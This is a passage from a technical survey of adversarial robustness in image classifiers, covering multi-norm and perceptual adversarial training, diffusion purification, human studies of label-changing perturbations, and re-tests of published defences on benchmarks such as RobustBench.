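ERMC is an earlier method that deploys a single network from such a curve. The figures come from AutoAttack, which is not specifically designed to mislead the router. Zhang and Wang also built an L∞ attack that pushes the router towards the L1 expert and that expert towards a wrong answer. Accuracy under this attack was 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. If the attack stayed within the usual L∞ budget, true union accuracy can be no higher than these two values. On CIFAR-100, that would put the mixture slightly below MSD's 15.2%.

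Allowing more specialised experts made standard tests even more misleading. On ImageNet-100, this raised L∞ accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.0% to 47.5% but lowered accuracy under the targeted attack from 38.2% to 15.7%.

Merging the specialists into one network leaves no router to attack. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train one copy of a network per norm, repeatedly average the copies' weights and restart each copy from the average. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 scored 46.2% under L∞ AutoAttack at 8/255 and 65.1% under L2 AutoAttack at 0.5, compared with 46.1% and 59.0% for MSD. They call the mean of the two scores, 55.7%, "union" robustness, but the share of pictures classified correctly under both attacks cannot exceed 46.2%. They did not test L1.

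### How far a list of types can go

The best evidence for joint training is Croce and Hein's experiment, in which three epochs of extreme-norm training raised accuracy under L1 attacks from 7.7% to 48.7%. Accuracy fell by about four points under L∞ attacks and one point on clean pictures. An attacker able to choose among the three norms would have fooled the original network on 92% of pictures and the fine-tuned one on 58%. The L2 results also show that training against some attack types can protect against some others.

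Each added attack type increases the computation needed for max or avg training, and an attacker can still use a type that the defender left out. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) describes this as a game in which the attacker has one set of attacks and the defender knows another, and the two sets may not overlap at all. Even a complete list of basic types would not include their combinations, such as the mixtures of L∞ noise and rotation that Tramèr and Boneh found to be stronger than either alone.

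Training on an additional norm does not necessarily help with other kinds of change. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with severe natural corruptions, such as blur and altered brightness, which none of the training had included. Adversarial training on L∞ alone gave 75.2% accuracy, and averaging L∞ and L2 gave 74.0%. MSD and extreme-norm training gave only 45.8% and 36.8%, but these two figures may be unreliable. On a related set of corrupted pictures, MSD's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 85.8% with a larger network, which suggests a fault in the test.

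Joint training is therefore worthwhile, despite its drawbacks, for attack types that the defender can specify in advance. For other types, the defender needs either to train against a broader attack or to use a defence that does not depend on the attack.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, replaces the list of attack types with one broad set of perturbations. It trains a model on attacks limited by LPIPS, the distance between a trained network's responses to the original and perturbed pictures. A single LPIPS limit allows slight noise, small shifts of pixels and changes of colour, provided that the network's responses to the two pictures differ only a little. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a model trained this way resisted L∞, L2, recolouring and spatial attacks, although it had not been trained specifically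 on any of them.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, object that the attacks in these tests were not fully unseen. The LPIPS attack was the strongest of those tested, and its set of perturbations contains a large part of the other attacks' sets. Much of the transfer may therefore come from overlap, as it did when L2 training protected against many L1 perturbations. Perceptual training still protects against several attack types by training on one, but its success gives less reason to expect protection from changes outside the LPIPS budget.

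### A penalty on variation

Dai and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which an attack is unforeseen only if it allows every perturbation allowed in training and others as well. An L∞ attack at 12/255 is unforeseen for a model trained at 8/255, so the definition covers larger perturbation sizes as well as new attack types.

They treat a classifier as a feature extractor h followed by a simple final classifier. If T(x) is the set of pictures that the attacker can make from x, the variation of the features is

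V(h, T) = E[ max over x₁, x₂ in T(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Variation limits how much worse the unforeseen attack can be. The worst picture in the training set S(x) and the worst picture in T(x) both lie in T(x), so on average their features differ by at most V(h, T). If the final classifier magnifies differences between features by a factor of at most σ, and the loss magnifies differences between outputs by at most ρ, then

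loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

The defender cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that variation over the larger set T is small when variation over the set S used in training is small, and add V(h, S) to the training loss as a penalty. This assumption is the weak point of the argument, because features that barely change within 8/255 could still change abruptly under larger perturbations.

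In their experiments, the penalty improved robustness to unforeseen attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Combined with perceptual training, it raised accuracy under LPIPS attacks by 21% over perceptual training alone. Perceptual training already uses attacks of that kind, so this gain is weaker evidence of robustness to unseen types. The combination also did better than earlier methods against a union of L∞, L2, spatial and recolouring attacks.

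### Purification under unseen L1 and L2 attacks

A purifier trained only on clean pictures is not fitted to any particular attack. Dou and colleagues gave up part of this advantage by fine-tuning their strongest version against L∞ attacks, then tested it under L1 and L2 attacks that were not used in training. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers.

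| Data | L∞, 8/255 (used in tuning) | L1, 12 (unseen) | L2, 1 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.9 | 41.2 | 43.3 |
| SVHN | 55.9 | 55.5 | 70.2 |

In their main experiments, Dou and colleagues attack with 200-step PGD, averaging the gradient at each step over 20 random runs of the purifier (expectation over transformation, or EOT). They do not name the attack they used for the results on unseen types, but it was probably the same one, since the L2 figures are identical to those in the main experiments.

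Accuracy under the unseen L1 attack was close to or above accuracy under the L∞ attack on all three data sets. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained network, by contrast, had 48.1% accuracy under L∞ attacks and 7.7% under L1 attacks. Tuning on L∞ also seems to have helped against other attack types. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 50.6% to 62.1% under L∞ attacks and from 64.5% to 73.6% under L2 attacks.

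These figures depend heavily on the strength of the attack. At the same L∞ budget, the tuned purifier scored 62.1% under PGD with EOT, 75.8% under AutoAttack and 85.4% under an attack that only approximates the purifier's gradient. The L1 result could also fall if someone finds a better L1 attack. The L2 results are not fully consistent, since the paper gives both 75.5% and 69.6% for a larger classifier at the same budget.

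Other purifiers from 2026 are hard to compare because their tests differ. *TARO* (2026) reports 88.6% accuracy at 8/255 in L∞, but against an attack of only 20 PGD steps with approximate gradients. The purifier in *NADD* (2026) did worse than adversarial training under PGD but better under AutoAttack. This result is consistent with Dou and colleagues' argument that AutoAttack overestimates the robustness of diffusion purifiers.

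In *PurSAMERE*, Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026) remove the randomness that makes such tests difficult. Their purifier searches near the input image for one that a denoising model reconstructs well after small amounts of noise are added. It uses the same noise samples every time, and the attacker in their tests knows them, so EOT is unnecessary. They report significant gains over earlier methods against an attacker with this knowledge. This comparison puts randomised purifiers at a disadvantage, which may lose most of their robustness once the attacker knows their random choices, according to earlier tests that the paper cites.

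### Updating a model after deployment

*Position* argues that robustness research wrongly treats a deployed model as fixed and offers no guidance on what to do once an attack succeeds. The paper proposes judging a defence partly by how quickly the defender can update it.

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, turn the idea into a test in which the defender learns of new attacks one at a time. After each discovery, the model's loss over all known attacks may rise to a higher limit for a grace period, then must return below a stricter one. Retraining from scratch on every known attack could meet the stricter limit but would need a long grace period, so they fine-tune the existing model for 10 epochs after 100 epochs of initial training.

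Fine-tuning on the new attack alone makes the model lose robustness to earlier ones. Dai and colleagues reduce this loss with a penalty on the distance that an attack can move the model's logits:

max over x′ in C(x) of ‖z(x′) − z(x)‖₂

where z(x) is the list of logits and C(x) is the set of pictures that the attack allows. If neither of two attacks can move the logits far from their clean values, the losses under the two attacks cannot differ much. The penalty resembles the second term of TRADES but uses Euclidean distance. Unlike the 2022 argument, this one does not require one perturbation set to contain the other.

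In a sequence of attacks that included L2, spatial and recolouring attacks, the penalty raised union accuracy over those three by 5.48%. Measuring how much the logits moved under random noise took less computation than using real attacks, and it helped the initial model resist new attacks. During fine-tuning, however, the penalty had to use real attacks to preserve robustness to earlier attacks.

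Updating cannot protect against the first use of an attack. The grace period starts when the defender discovers the attack, and the test measures loss only over known attacks. An attacker who keeps a method secret can therefore exploit it until someone notices, while the defence still meets both limits. Updating is most useful where attacks recur and the defender can detect them, as with a spam filter. It helps much less where a single successful attack does the damage. In those cases, protection depends on how well the initial model resists unseen attacks.

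## Human studies of when a larger change alters the right answer

Robust accuracy is a sound measure only while a person would still give the changed picture its original label. Human judgement therefore limits how large a change a model should be robust to.

### Sensitivity and invariance errors

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two errors a model can make on a changed picture. In a sensitivity error, the model changes its answer although people would keep the original label. In an invariance error, the model keeps its answer although people would switch to another class. Ordinary attacks search only for sensitivity errors.

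Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people put picture x in a different class. If a model never changes its answer within a budget above ε*(x), it must make an invariance error on the changed picture, because it keeps its answer when people change theirs. A budget below ε*(x) avoids this error, but the model then has no guaranteed protection against larger changes, many of which still leave the object recognisable to people.

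The conflict would disappear under a measure of size that placed every picture in x's class closer to x than any picture from another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could label a new picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known one.

### Digits that people relabelled

They tested the idea on MNIST, the only image dataset on which models had become robust to large Lp perturbations. To alter an 8, for example, their program searches the training digits of other classes, rotates and shifts them slightly to line up with the 8, and picks the closest match. The L0 version then groups the differing pixels into clusters and copies over only some of them. Its successful changes altered a median of 25 pixels. The L∞ version uses the full perturbation limit of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the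 researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. The last two columns of the table give the share of digits relabelled by people on which a network's answer matched the new label.

| Change allowed | Relabelled, made by program | Relabelled, made by hand | Undefended network agrees | Network trained with L∞ PGD at 0.3 agrees |
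|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 55% | not reported | 80% | 56% |
| L∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% | 33% | 0% |
| L∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% | 51% | 16% |

The undefended network was often wrong, but all five defended models did worse on every kind of change. The percentages come from small numbers of digit images, since few of the L∞ changes at 0.3 succeeded.

Even a correct certificate does not prevent invariance errors, because it guarantees accuracy on the original labels. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model proven to be at least 87% accurate on MNIST under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated images with changes of that size, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

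Training with larger budgets made models match human labels less often. This also happened beyond the training budget, where a model trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits changed by 0.3 or more. Robustness transferred poorly to changes larger than the training budget, as a model trained at 0.3 has very little at 0.4.

Accuracy on unperturbed images doesn't reveal the problem, because MNIST contains only neat, centred digits. For instance, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even after L∞ changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training brought models' answers closer to people's, but models trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended model.

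These budgets are around ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so the experiment doesn't show that the usual budget is too large.

### Human accuracy at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran AutoAttack at the usual budget of 8/255 on their best network, which had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Under attack, the network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

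The three people were right on about 64% of the attacked images. If they had also been right on all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would have been 90.46%. Nobody checked those images, so 90.46% is an upper estimate. It also measures how well people classify images altered to fool a network, which is easier than classifying images altered to fool people.

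The attack does not explain all of the missing 9.5 points, because CIFAR-10 images are tiny and people misread some of the clean ones. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which suggests that the attack accounts for roughly six of those points.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an attacked image valid if two of the four labellers, or one with high confidence, gave it the original label. By this rule, 727 images, about 7% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others showed no clear object. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for humans to 96.46%.

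This correction can only raise the network's score. If an attack turned a cat into a dog and the network still answered "cat", the benchmark counted the answer as correct and nobody checked the image. The study therefore could not find such invariance errors, and counting them too might lower the score.

### How far networks are from the human figure

The same paper estimates what it would take for networks to catch up. Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with a formula:

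L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, but E does not. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

With perfect synthetic images, the fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Reaching the human figure would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of the time. The best network took a little over 10²¹ operations to train, so the estimate is an extrapolation of almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that training methods don't improve. The predicted plateau matches the human figure, but the match is weak support for either number, because the plateau is extrapolated so far and the human figure comes from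 so few people.

Robust accuracy has improved little since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a modified version of the same network, as the most robust on CIFAR-10, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because an attack adapted to the modification lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. The original network therefore remains first there at 73.71%, about 17 points below the human estimate.

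### Whether small perturbations also affect people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues showed 38 people ImageNet pictures for 63 to 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random patterns. The participants chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbations had an L∞ size of 32/255 and targeted ten ordinary networks, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring in the human eye.

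People made more errors on adversarial pictures than on control pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down, so lower image quality alone doesn't explain the effect. In another test, where neither of the two options was correct, people chose the attacker's target more often than chance. Viewers without a time limit could generally still name the object.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255. About 100 people in each condition saw two altered copies of one picture and chose the copy that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In one experiment the picture showed neither class in question, so a participant might have to choose which of two copies of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. With changes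 of two steps, people chose the copy that the attack favoured 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A network that was not used to make the images chose it 85.3% of the time.

The bias was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the change, but people still made few errors, even at 16 steps, when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify the altered pictures.

Attacks on robust networks affect people far more. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered ImageNet pictures within an L2 budget of 30, ten times the usual size. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, that budget changes each colour value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine animal categories.

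Perturbations computed against an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect on people. With perturbations computed against a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original class, but random guessing among nine options would also be wrong 89% of the time. Targeted attacks give better evidence that the pictures showed another animal, because people chose the target animal about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Results varied little across viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, all of which are brief.

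Changes within the usual L∞ budget can also mislead people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience who saw pictures altered by at most 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. They mostly took an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common such pictures are.

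The answer options given to participants can create some of the apparent agreement between people and networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict a network's label for images designed to fool it, including patterns that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement fell almost to chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. People had apparently been making educated guesses from features such as colour.

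*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked people whether bird pictures had been altered, using perturbations from 1/255 to 8/255. People can notice a change without being misled by it, so their answers can't show how large a perturbation must be to change the correct label.

### Contrast, the attacked model and the test budget

The perturbation size that changes the correct label varies from picture to picture. Addepalli and colleagues found that low-contrast pictures from CIFAR-10 and SVHN changed class at sizes that left high-contrast pictures recognisable. A likely reason is that an attacker who can change every value by up to ε can erase the boundary between two areas whose values differ by up to 2ε. At ε = 16/255, the attacker can remove any edge with a difference of 32 steps or less. That may be the whole outline of a grey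 bird against a grey sky, while a black-and-white sign would lose only a small part of its contrast.

A single budget is therefore too large for some images and too small for others, and the proportions differ between datasets. Addepalli and colleagues put the limit for imperceptible changes on SVHN at 4/255, half their limit for CIFAR-10, again judging by example images.

How much an attack changes people's answers depends at least as much on the attacked model as on the picture. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, with the same starting pictures and perturbation budget, attacks on non-robust networks had almost no effect on people's answers, while attacks on robust networks changed nearly all of them. Attacks on better-defended models therefore tend to produce test images that have lost more of their original content, so human accuracy measured on attacks against one network can't serve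 as a fixed ceiling for other networks.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the original labels still work for comparing most defences, because few pictures change class and current networks are well below human accuracy. Small differences between networks near 90% accuracy would mean little. For larger perturbations, a fair test requires either human checks of the attacked pictures or an attack that tends to preserve the label.

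Addepalli and colleagues measure accuracy at a perturbation size of 16/255 using Square Attack and Ray-S, neither of which needs gradients. These attacks take 5,000 to 10,000 queries per image and may miss label-preserving changes that a better search would find, so the measured accuracy may be too high.

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small perturbations transfers to large ones that preserve the label. The experiments on models trained at 8/255 and tested at 16/255 don't answer it, because nobody checked which of the attacked pictures still showed their original class. The models scored higher under Square Attack's random search than under a gradient attack of the same size. Some of that gap probably comes from pictures that had changed class and some from the weakness of random search, but separating the two would require human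 labels.

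## Re-tests of published defences

The people who build a new defence usually measure its accuracy themselves, and they choose the attack, the norm and the perturbation budget. A re-test can change all three. Some re-tests run the same attacks on many published models, which allows comparisons across norms and perturbation sizes. Others try to defeat a single defence with an attack designed for it.

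### Thirty defences in four norms

Scionis and colleagues attacked 20 CIFAR-10 models and 10 ImageNet models in L0, L1, L2 and L∞, regardless of the norm used in training. Each test used 1,000 images, so differences of two or three percentage points may be due to chance. The table gives some of the models' accuracy under AutoAttack, which has no L0 version, at the usual perturbation budgets for each dataset.

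| Model | Norm used in training | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large network | L∞ | 9.1 | 64.2 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L∞ | 5.3 | 65.7 | 57.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | L2 | 43.1 | 77.1 | 44.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 52.0 | 62.2 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1, L2 and L∞ | 41.3 | 58.9 | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, WideResNet | L∞ | 8.6 | 6.5 | 45.2 |
| ImageNet, XCiT | L∞ | 36.0 | 27.5 | 46.0 |
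| ImageNet, highest L1 and L2 accuracy | L∞ | 40.9 | 34.3 | 51.3 |

The large L∞-trained network is almost as accurate under L2 attacks as under L∞ attacks, but it loses nearly all its accuracy under L1 attacks. The two ResNet-18 networks are a fairer comparison because they come from the same research team, although their training data may differ. The L2-trained one is 38 points more accurate under L1 attacks and 11 points more accurate under L2 attacks, but 13.5 points less accurate under L∞ attacks. In ImageNet experiments by Kang and colleagues, L2 training also carried over to other attack types better than L∞ training did.

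More surprisingly, the L2-trained network also beats the model trained on all three norms in every column. The three-norm model is an early one, from the team that proposed MSD in 2020. The L2-trained network dates from 2021, and its RobustBench label suggests that its training included images from a diffusion model. The result shows that better data and methods can matter more than which norms are used in training, not that joint training is a mistake. These accuracies don't give union accuracy, which could be lower than the lowest of the three for either model.

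Robustness to L0 attacks hardly carries over to the other norms, but robustness to the other norms carries over somewhat to L0 attacks. Over the whole L0 robustness curve, the three-norm model ranked second and the L1-trained model third. Part of the reason is probably that an L1 budget of 12 includes every change to 12 or fewer colour values, whereas L0 training never includes a faint change to the whole picture.

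Accuracy is also more likely to be overstated when it is measured in a norm that the model was not trained on. On the four CIFAR-10 models trained only on L2, AutoAttack and the strongest combination of minimum-norm attacks agreed to within 0.1 points at the usual L2 budget. On the L∞-trained ImageNet models, the combination lowered L2 accuracy by up to 4.8 points more than AutoAttack did, leaving one model at 15.5% instead of 20.3%.

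### Newer ImageNet models

Three ImageNet models from a 2023 paper by Singh, Croce and Hein rank near the top in all four norms, although they were trained only against L∞ attacks. Greater L∞ robustness does not explain this transfer, since the WideResNet and the XCiT in the table have almost the same L∞ accuracy, but the XCiT is about four times as accurate under L1 and L2 attacks.

Scionis and colleagues give no reason, but architecture may be one. RobustBench lists the five models that transfer best as transformers or recent convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, and the other five as ResNets or WideResNets. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* also found that ConvNeXt networks did best across norms. But the newer models were also trained with newer methods and had higher clean accuracy, and nobody has separated these effects here. A convincing test would train an old and a new architecture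 in exactly the same way.

### Rankings over the whole curve

A model's rank at one budget can differ greatly from its rank over a range of budgets. The L1-trained CIFAR-10 model ranks 14th of 20 at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, behind most of the L∞-trained models, but third over its whole L2 curve. The three-norm model rises from 16th to seventh. The L∞-trained models evidently lose accuracy faster as L2 perturbations grow. An L2 change of 0.5 spread evenly over a picture stays well within the 8/255 limit used in L∞ training, but larger L2 changes can far exceed that limit.

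The order of models at large perturbation sizes seems more stable in L∞ than in L2. All ten ImageNet models moved at least two places as the L∞ budget varied, but Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair whose order flipped beyond the usual budget. In that pair, the WideResNet overtakes a Swin transformer that leads by almost nine points at 4/255. Most of the other movement must therefore happen at smaller budgets, where clean accuracy matters more, or among nearly tied models. The usual L∞ ranking may be a reasonable guide to larger L∞ perturbations, at least among these models, while the usual L2 ranking is a poor guide to larger L2 perturbations.

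To avoid choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues rank models by a "Defense Optimality Index", the area under a model's robustness curve divided by the area under an ideal curve. For each image, the ideal curve uses whichever model in the pool is hardest to fool. Let d(x) be the smallest perturbation found that fools a given model on image x, and D(x) the largest such value over all the models. The area under a robustness curve equals the average of d(x), so

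index = average of d(x) / average of D(x)

Suppose fooling model A takes perturbations of 1 and 3 on two images, and fooling model B takes 2 and 1. The ideal values are 2 and 3, so A has an index of 80% and B has 60%. If a third model needs perturbations of 5 and 0, the ideal values become 5 and 3, and the indices of A and B fall to 50% and 37.5%. A new model can therefore lower all existing scores, but it cannot change their order, because they share the same denominator. Scionis and colleagues keep the pool of models fixed so that scores stay comparable.

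The top L∞ model has an index of 87.7% in L∞ but ranks 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. A weakness of the index is that it counts robustness at every perturbation size that at least one model in the pool still resists, without checking whether the picture still shows its original class.

### Another estimate of the drop between norms

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) compared ten L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench and reported that accuracy was on average 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm than under L∞. The abstract describes this as the gap between average and worst-case robustness, but in the results that gap is 11.2 points.

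The drop is much larger in the data from Scionis and colleagues. Across their 11 conventional L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, accuracy is about 50 points lower under L1 than under L∞ at the usual budgets. Talluri used L1 budgets from 1 to 10, all below the usual 12, and only one L1 attack, both of which would make the drop look smaller. Talluri also doesn't explain how results from several budgets were combined into one accuracy per norm. Some of the paper's baseline figures are wrong, such as a robust accuracy of 71.07% for a model that RobustBench lists at 63.35%. L∞-trained models are least robust under L1 in both comparisons, but Talluri's 23.5 points are not a reliable measure of the drop.

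### RobustBench and its current leaders

RobustBench accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness in their answers, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Croce and colleagues explain that defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The rules make AutoAttack's results more trustworthy, but they exclude most purifiers and also randomised defences that have guarantees, such as randomized smoothing.

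A fixed set of attacks can rank the wrong model first, even among models that meet the rules. Bunzel lists MeanSparse first in all four tracks, including CIFAR-10 under L∞, but it leads none of them on RobustBench, which also counts results from adapted attacks.

| Track | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse on RobustBench | Leader on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28 | 73.10 | 73.71 (WideResNet-94-16) |
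| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28 | 84.33 | 84.97 (WideResNet-70-16) |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78 | 42.25 | 42.66 (WideResNet-70-16) |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12 | 58.92 | 59.68 (Swin-L) |

In each track, the leader has the same architecture as MeanSparse but without the MeanSparse modification. The first two columns differ by only two to three points, but that is enough to turn an apparent improvement into a slight loss.

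*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists the first leader in the table, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, as first on CIFAR-10. That paper used only a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, one of AutoAttack's four attacks, but its accuracies were only about half a point above the leaderboard's. Measurements of conventional adversarially trained models therefore seem fairly stable.

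Bunzel counted 186 robust models in the four tracks, none newer than 2024, and compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary models. Where an ordinary model with the same architecture was available, the robust ones were on average 7.9 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 in the L∞ track and 4.0 points less accurate in the L2 track. The gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models. The best recent ones lose less accuracy, but the ten most robust models in the CIFAR-10 L∞ track still average 93.65% clean accuracy, against 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

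### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

Defences that do not rely on adversarial training have often fared much worse. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* describes three re-tests of groups of defences. In the first, Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and got past the seven that relied on obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking. In 2020, a team led by Tramèr broke all 13 defences it tested, which had appeared between 2018 and 2020.

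These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, because the samples weren't random. But the original tests repeatedly made the mistake of relying on gradients that the defence had made useless. Croce and Hein ran a broader check, using AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, they found lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

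Carlini and colleagues' 2019 guide to testing was partly a response to such failures. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) picks out three of its recommendations, which are using adaptive attacks, using several kinds of attack, and checking that each has converged. AutoAttack covers the last two without tuning, but not the first, because it runs the same four attacks on every model.

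Earlier evaluations of diffusion purification made two further errors. Attacking a purifier properly requires computing gradients through many denoising steps, but these evaluations used approximate or faulty gradients. They also sampled too few of the purifier's random runs. As Talluri recounts, Kassis and colleagues corrected both errors in *DiffBreak* (2025), and the robustness of diffusion purification collapsed, even when the defence took a vote across several runs. *DiffHammer* (2024) had independently reached similar conclusions.

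Dou and colleagues' tuned purifier was 23 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under PGD averaged over 20 runs than under an attack with approximate gradients. Talluri suggests sampling at least 50 runs when testing a randomised defence, so even the lower accuracy may be an overestimate.

Adversarial training can also mask gradients. Talluri cites a 2025 paper by Li, Liang and others, which found that this can happen with TRADES at certain combinations of batch size, learning rate and robustness weight. A robust accuracy measured for one TRADES model therefore may not apply to another trained with different settings.

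### A re-test that exceeded its budget

Re-tests can also contain errors. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a multi-resolution self-ensemble, which combines predictions from several versions of a picture and several layers of one network. Zhang and colleagues then reported that an adaptive attack reduced the ensemble's accuracy to near zero at a perturbation size of 8/255.

In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort describes an error in the attack's code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds and limited the perturbation in each round to 8/255, but measured from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. The total change was therefore about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Zhang and Tramèr, two of the researchers behind the attack, acknowledged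 the mistake.

With the limit enforced, Fort measured an accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. Fort, who helped to invent the defence, called this figure preliminary. It also can't simply replace the earlier result, because Fort attacked a stronger version of the defence than Zhang and colleagues did. The near-zero result at 8/255 is invalid, but this exchange doesn't establish how robust the version attacked by Zhang and colleagues is. Measuring the distance between each final picture and its original would have caught the error.

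### Signs that an attack is failing

Some results are impossible for a correct measurement of robust accuracy, or at least very unlikely. They suggest that the attack has missed adversarial examples:

- **Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget.** An attacker who can change everything can replace the picture with one that the model puts in another class. True robust accuracy is then zero for any model that gives more than one answer.
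- **Accuracy rises or barely falls as the budget grows.** Teymourian and colleagues' collapsed model under FGSM and DINOv2 under PGD both showed this pattern, and stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of both to almost zero.
- **A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.** More information should help the attacker, yet Square Attack broke a CIFAR-10 model that had kept all of its clean accuracy under FAB.

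The first check needs only one more run, at a very large perturbation budget. Passing it proves little, because an attack that succeeds with very large changes may still miss small ones that would also fool the model.

Talluri's framework tries to detect gradient masking automatically, and its full set of checks flagged 11 of 12 known cases. But Talluri chose the threshold for one of the main signals using those same 12 cases, so the detector may do worse on new ones. That signal is also odd because it treats a large average gradient as evidence of masking, even though the vanishing gradients that stop PGD are close to zero.

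### What a re-test can refute

A successful attack can refute a claimed accuracy only if the re-test follows the rules under which the claim was made. The confidence-calibrated model of Stutz, Hein and Schiele scored 0.0% in L1, L2 and L∞ in tests by Scionis and colleagues. The model is meant to reject images it classifies with low confidence, but the tests counted every wrong answer regardless of confidence. The scores show that the classifier is not robust without rejection, but its designers never intended it to be used that way.

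A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Scionis and colleagues' attacks came within about 2% of the best result from their whole pool, but stronger attacks may exist outside it. The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, so, as they acknowledge, it cannot fairly test a defence that hides its gradients.

Comparing two defences is also uncertain when both accuracies are upper bounds. To save computation, Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence briefly and dropping it if its curve already lies below an established defence's full-test curve. More queries could only lower the new curve, but a better attack might lower the established one even further. This is unlikely to matter in their example, where the two models are about 30 points apart at 8/255, but it matters a lot for the gaps of a point or less at the top of RobustBench, as the MeanSparse results illustrate.

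A proof would settle a comparison between two models if one model's guaranteed accuracy exceeded the other's measured accuracy. Even then, the software that checks the proof has to be correct, and Talluri notes that a 2025 benchmark, *SoundnessBench*, exposed bugs in three established neural-network verifiers.

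## Observations of physical attacks and deployed systems

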